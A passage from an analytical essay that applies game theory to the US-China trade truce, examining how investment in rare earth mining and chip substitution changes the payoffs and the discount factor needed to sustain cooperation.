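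The next few weeks will test these games, as the comment period on the new tariffs closes on January 5, the truce ends on January 10 and the hearings open on January 25. If Washington keeps the total at 20 percent and China leaves its 24 percent tariff suspended, the outcome will again fit both the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. If Washington goes higher and China restores its tariff, that is tit-for-tat, which both games also allow. The outcome would favour chicken, with China giving way, only if Washington goes higher and China does not retaliate.

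### A truce as preparation for the next round

Some observers think neither side treats the truce as cooperation. A Guardian column, which ChinaTechNews reposted as *The US-China trade war seems to have subsided* (2026), argues that both governments are using it to gain an advantage in a next round they consider inevitable. The United States is putting hundreds of millions of dollars into mining and processing rare earths and other critical minerals. China has threatened to punish countries that try to depend less on its minerals. In 2025, Al Majalla's *US–China trade truce is a pause for breath* similarly said Beijing saw the Geneva truce as a pause to adjust its strategy for a long rivalry.

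Preparation alone doesn't reveal how a government ranks the outcomes. Even a player in a stag hunt or a harmony game has reason to find new supplies if it thinks the other side might cut off its existing ones. China's pressure on third countries is better evidence, because it keeps others dependent and doesn't protect China from anything. Xi has described the aim as deterrence. The column quotes him calling during the pandemic for a "powerful countermeasure" against foreigners who cut off China's supplies. Taken at face value, his statement implies P > S, since he would rather retaliate than leave a cutoff unanswered, but it doesn't show how he ranks T.

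Preparation changes the payoffs, whatever the motive. In the chip and rare earth game, n was the net gain to the United States from withholding chips and h was the damage from losing Chinese rare earths. The payoffs were T = n, R = 0, P = n − h and S = −h. The minimum discount factor for cooperation is (T − R)/(T − P), which here equals n/h. With n = 2 and h = 4, the minimum is 0.5. If new American mines and refineries cut h to 3, the minimum rises to 0.67. At h = 2 it reaches 1, and below that the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to deadlock. If Washington uses a truce to reduce its dependence, it therefore makes the next truce harder to sustain.

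That point is a long way off. The column cites an International Energy Agency estimate that losing Chinese rare earth magnets could cost the American and European economies about $1.5 trillion a year, or roughly 3 percent of their combined GDP.

China's preparations move the American payoffs in the opposite direction. If Chinese factories could replace American chips completely, withholding the chips would no longer slow China down or speed up its substitutes. Washington would only lose the remaining sales, so n would be negative and selling would be the better move whatever China did. The outcome depends on which country ends its dependence on the other first. If the United States does so while China still needs American chips, Washington has less reason to make a deal. If China does so first, Washington has little left to withhold. If both do so at about the same time, neither can do the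 other much harm, though both will have paid for mines, refineries and chip factories they wouldn't otherwise have built.

This also weakens the usual argument from repetition, which assumes the payoffs stay the same in every round. A government that expects its leverage to shrink may want to use it soon, and its rival may want to delay.

The column's remedy is for the two governments to agree on which goods are legitimate security risks and not to restrict ordinary commerce. This would help most in a stag hunt, where each government restricts trade partly because it misreads the other's restrictions. It would help less in a prisoner's dilemma, because a government tempted to restrict more would argue for a longer list of risks. The September lists are a small step in this direction, but they cover goods that neither government considered sensitive.
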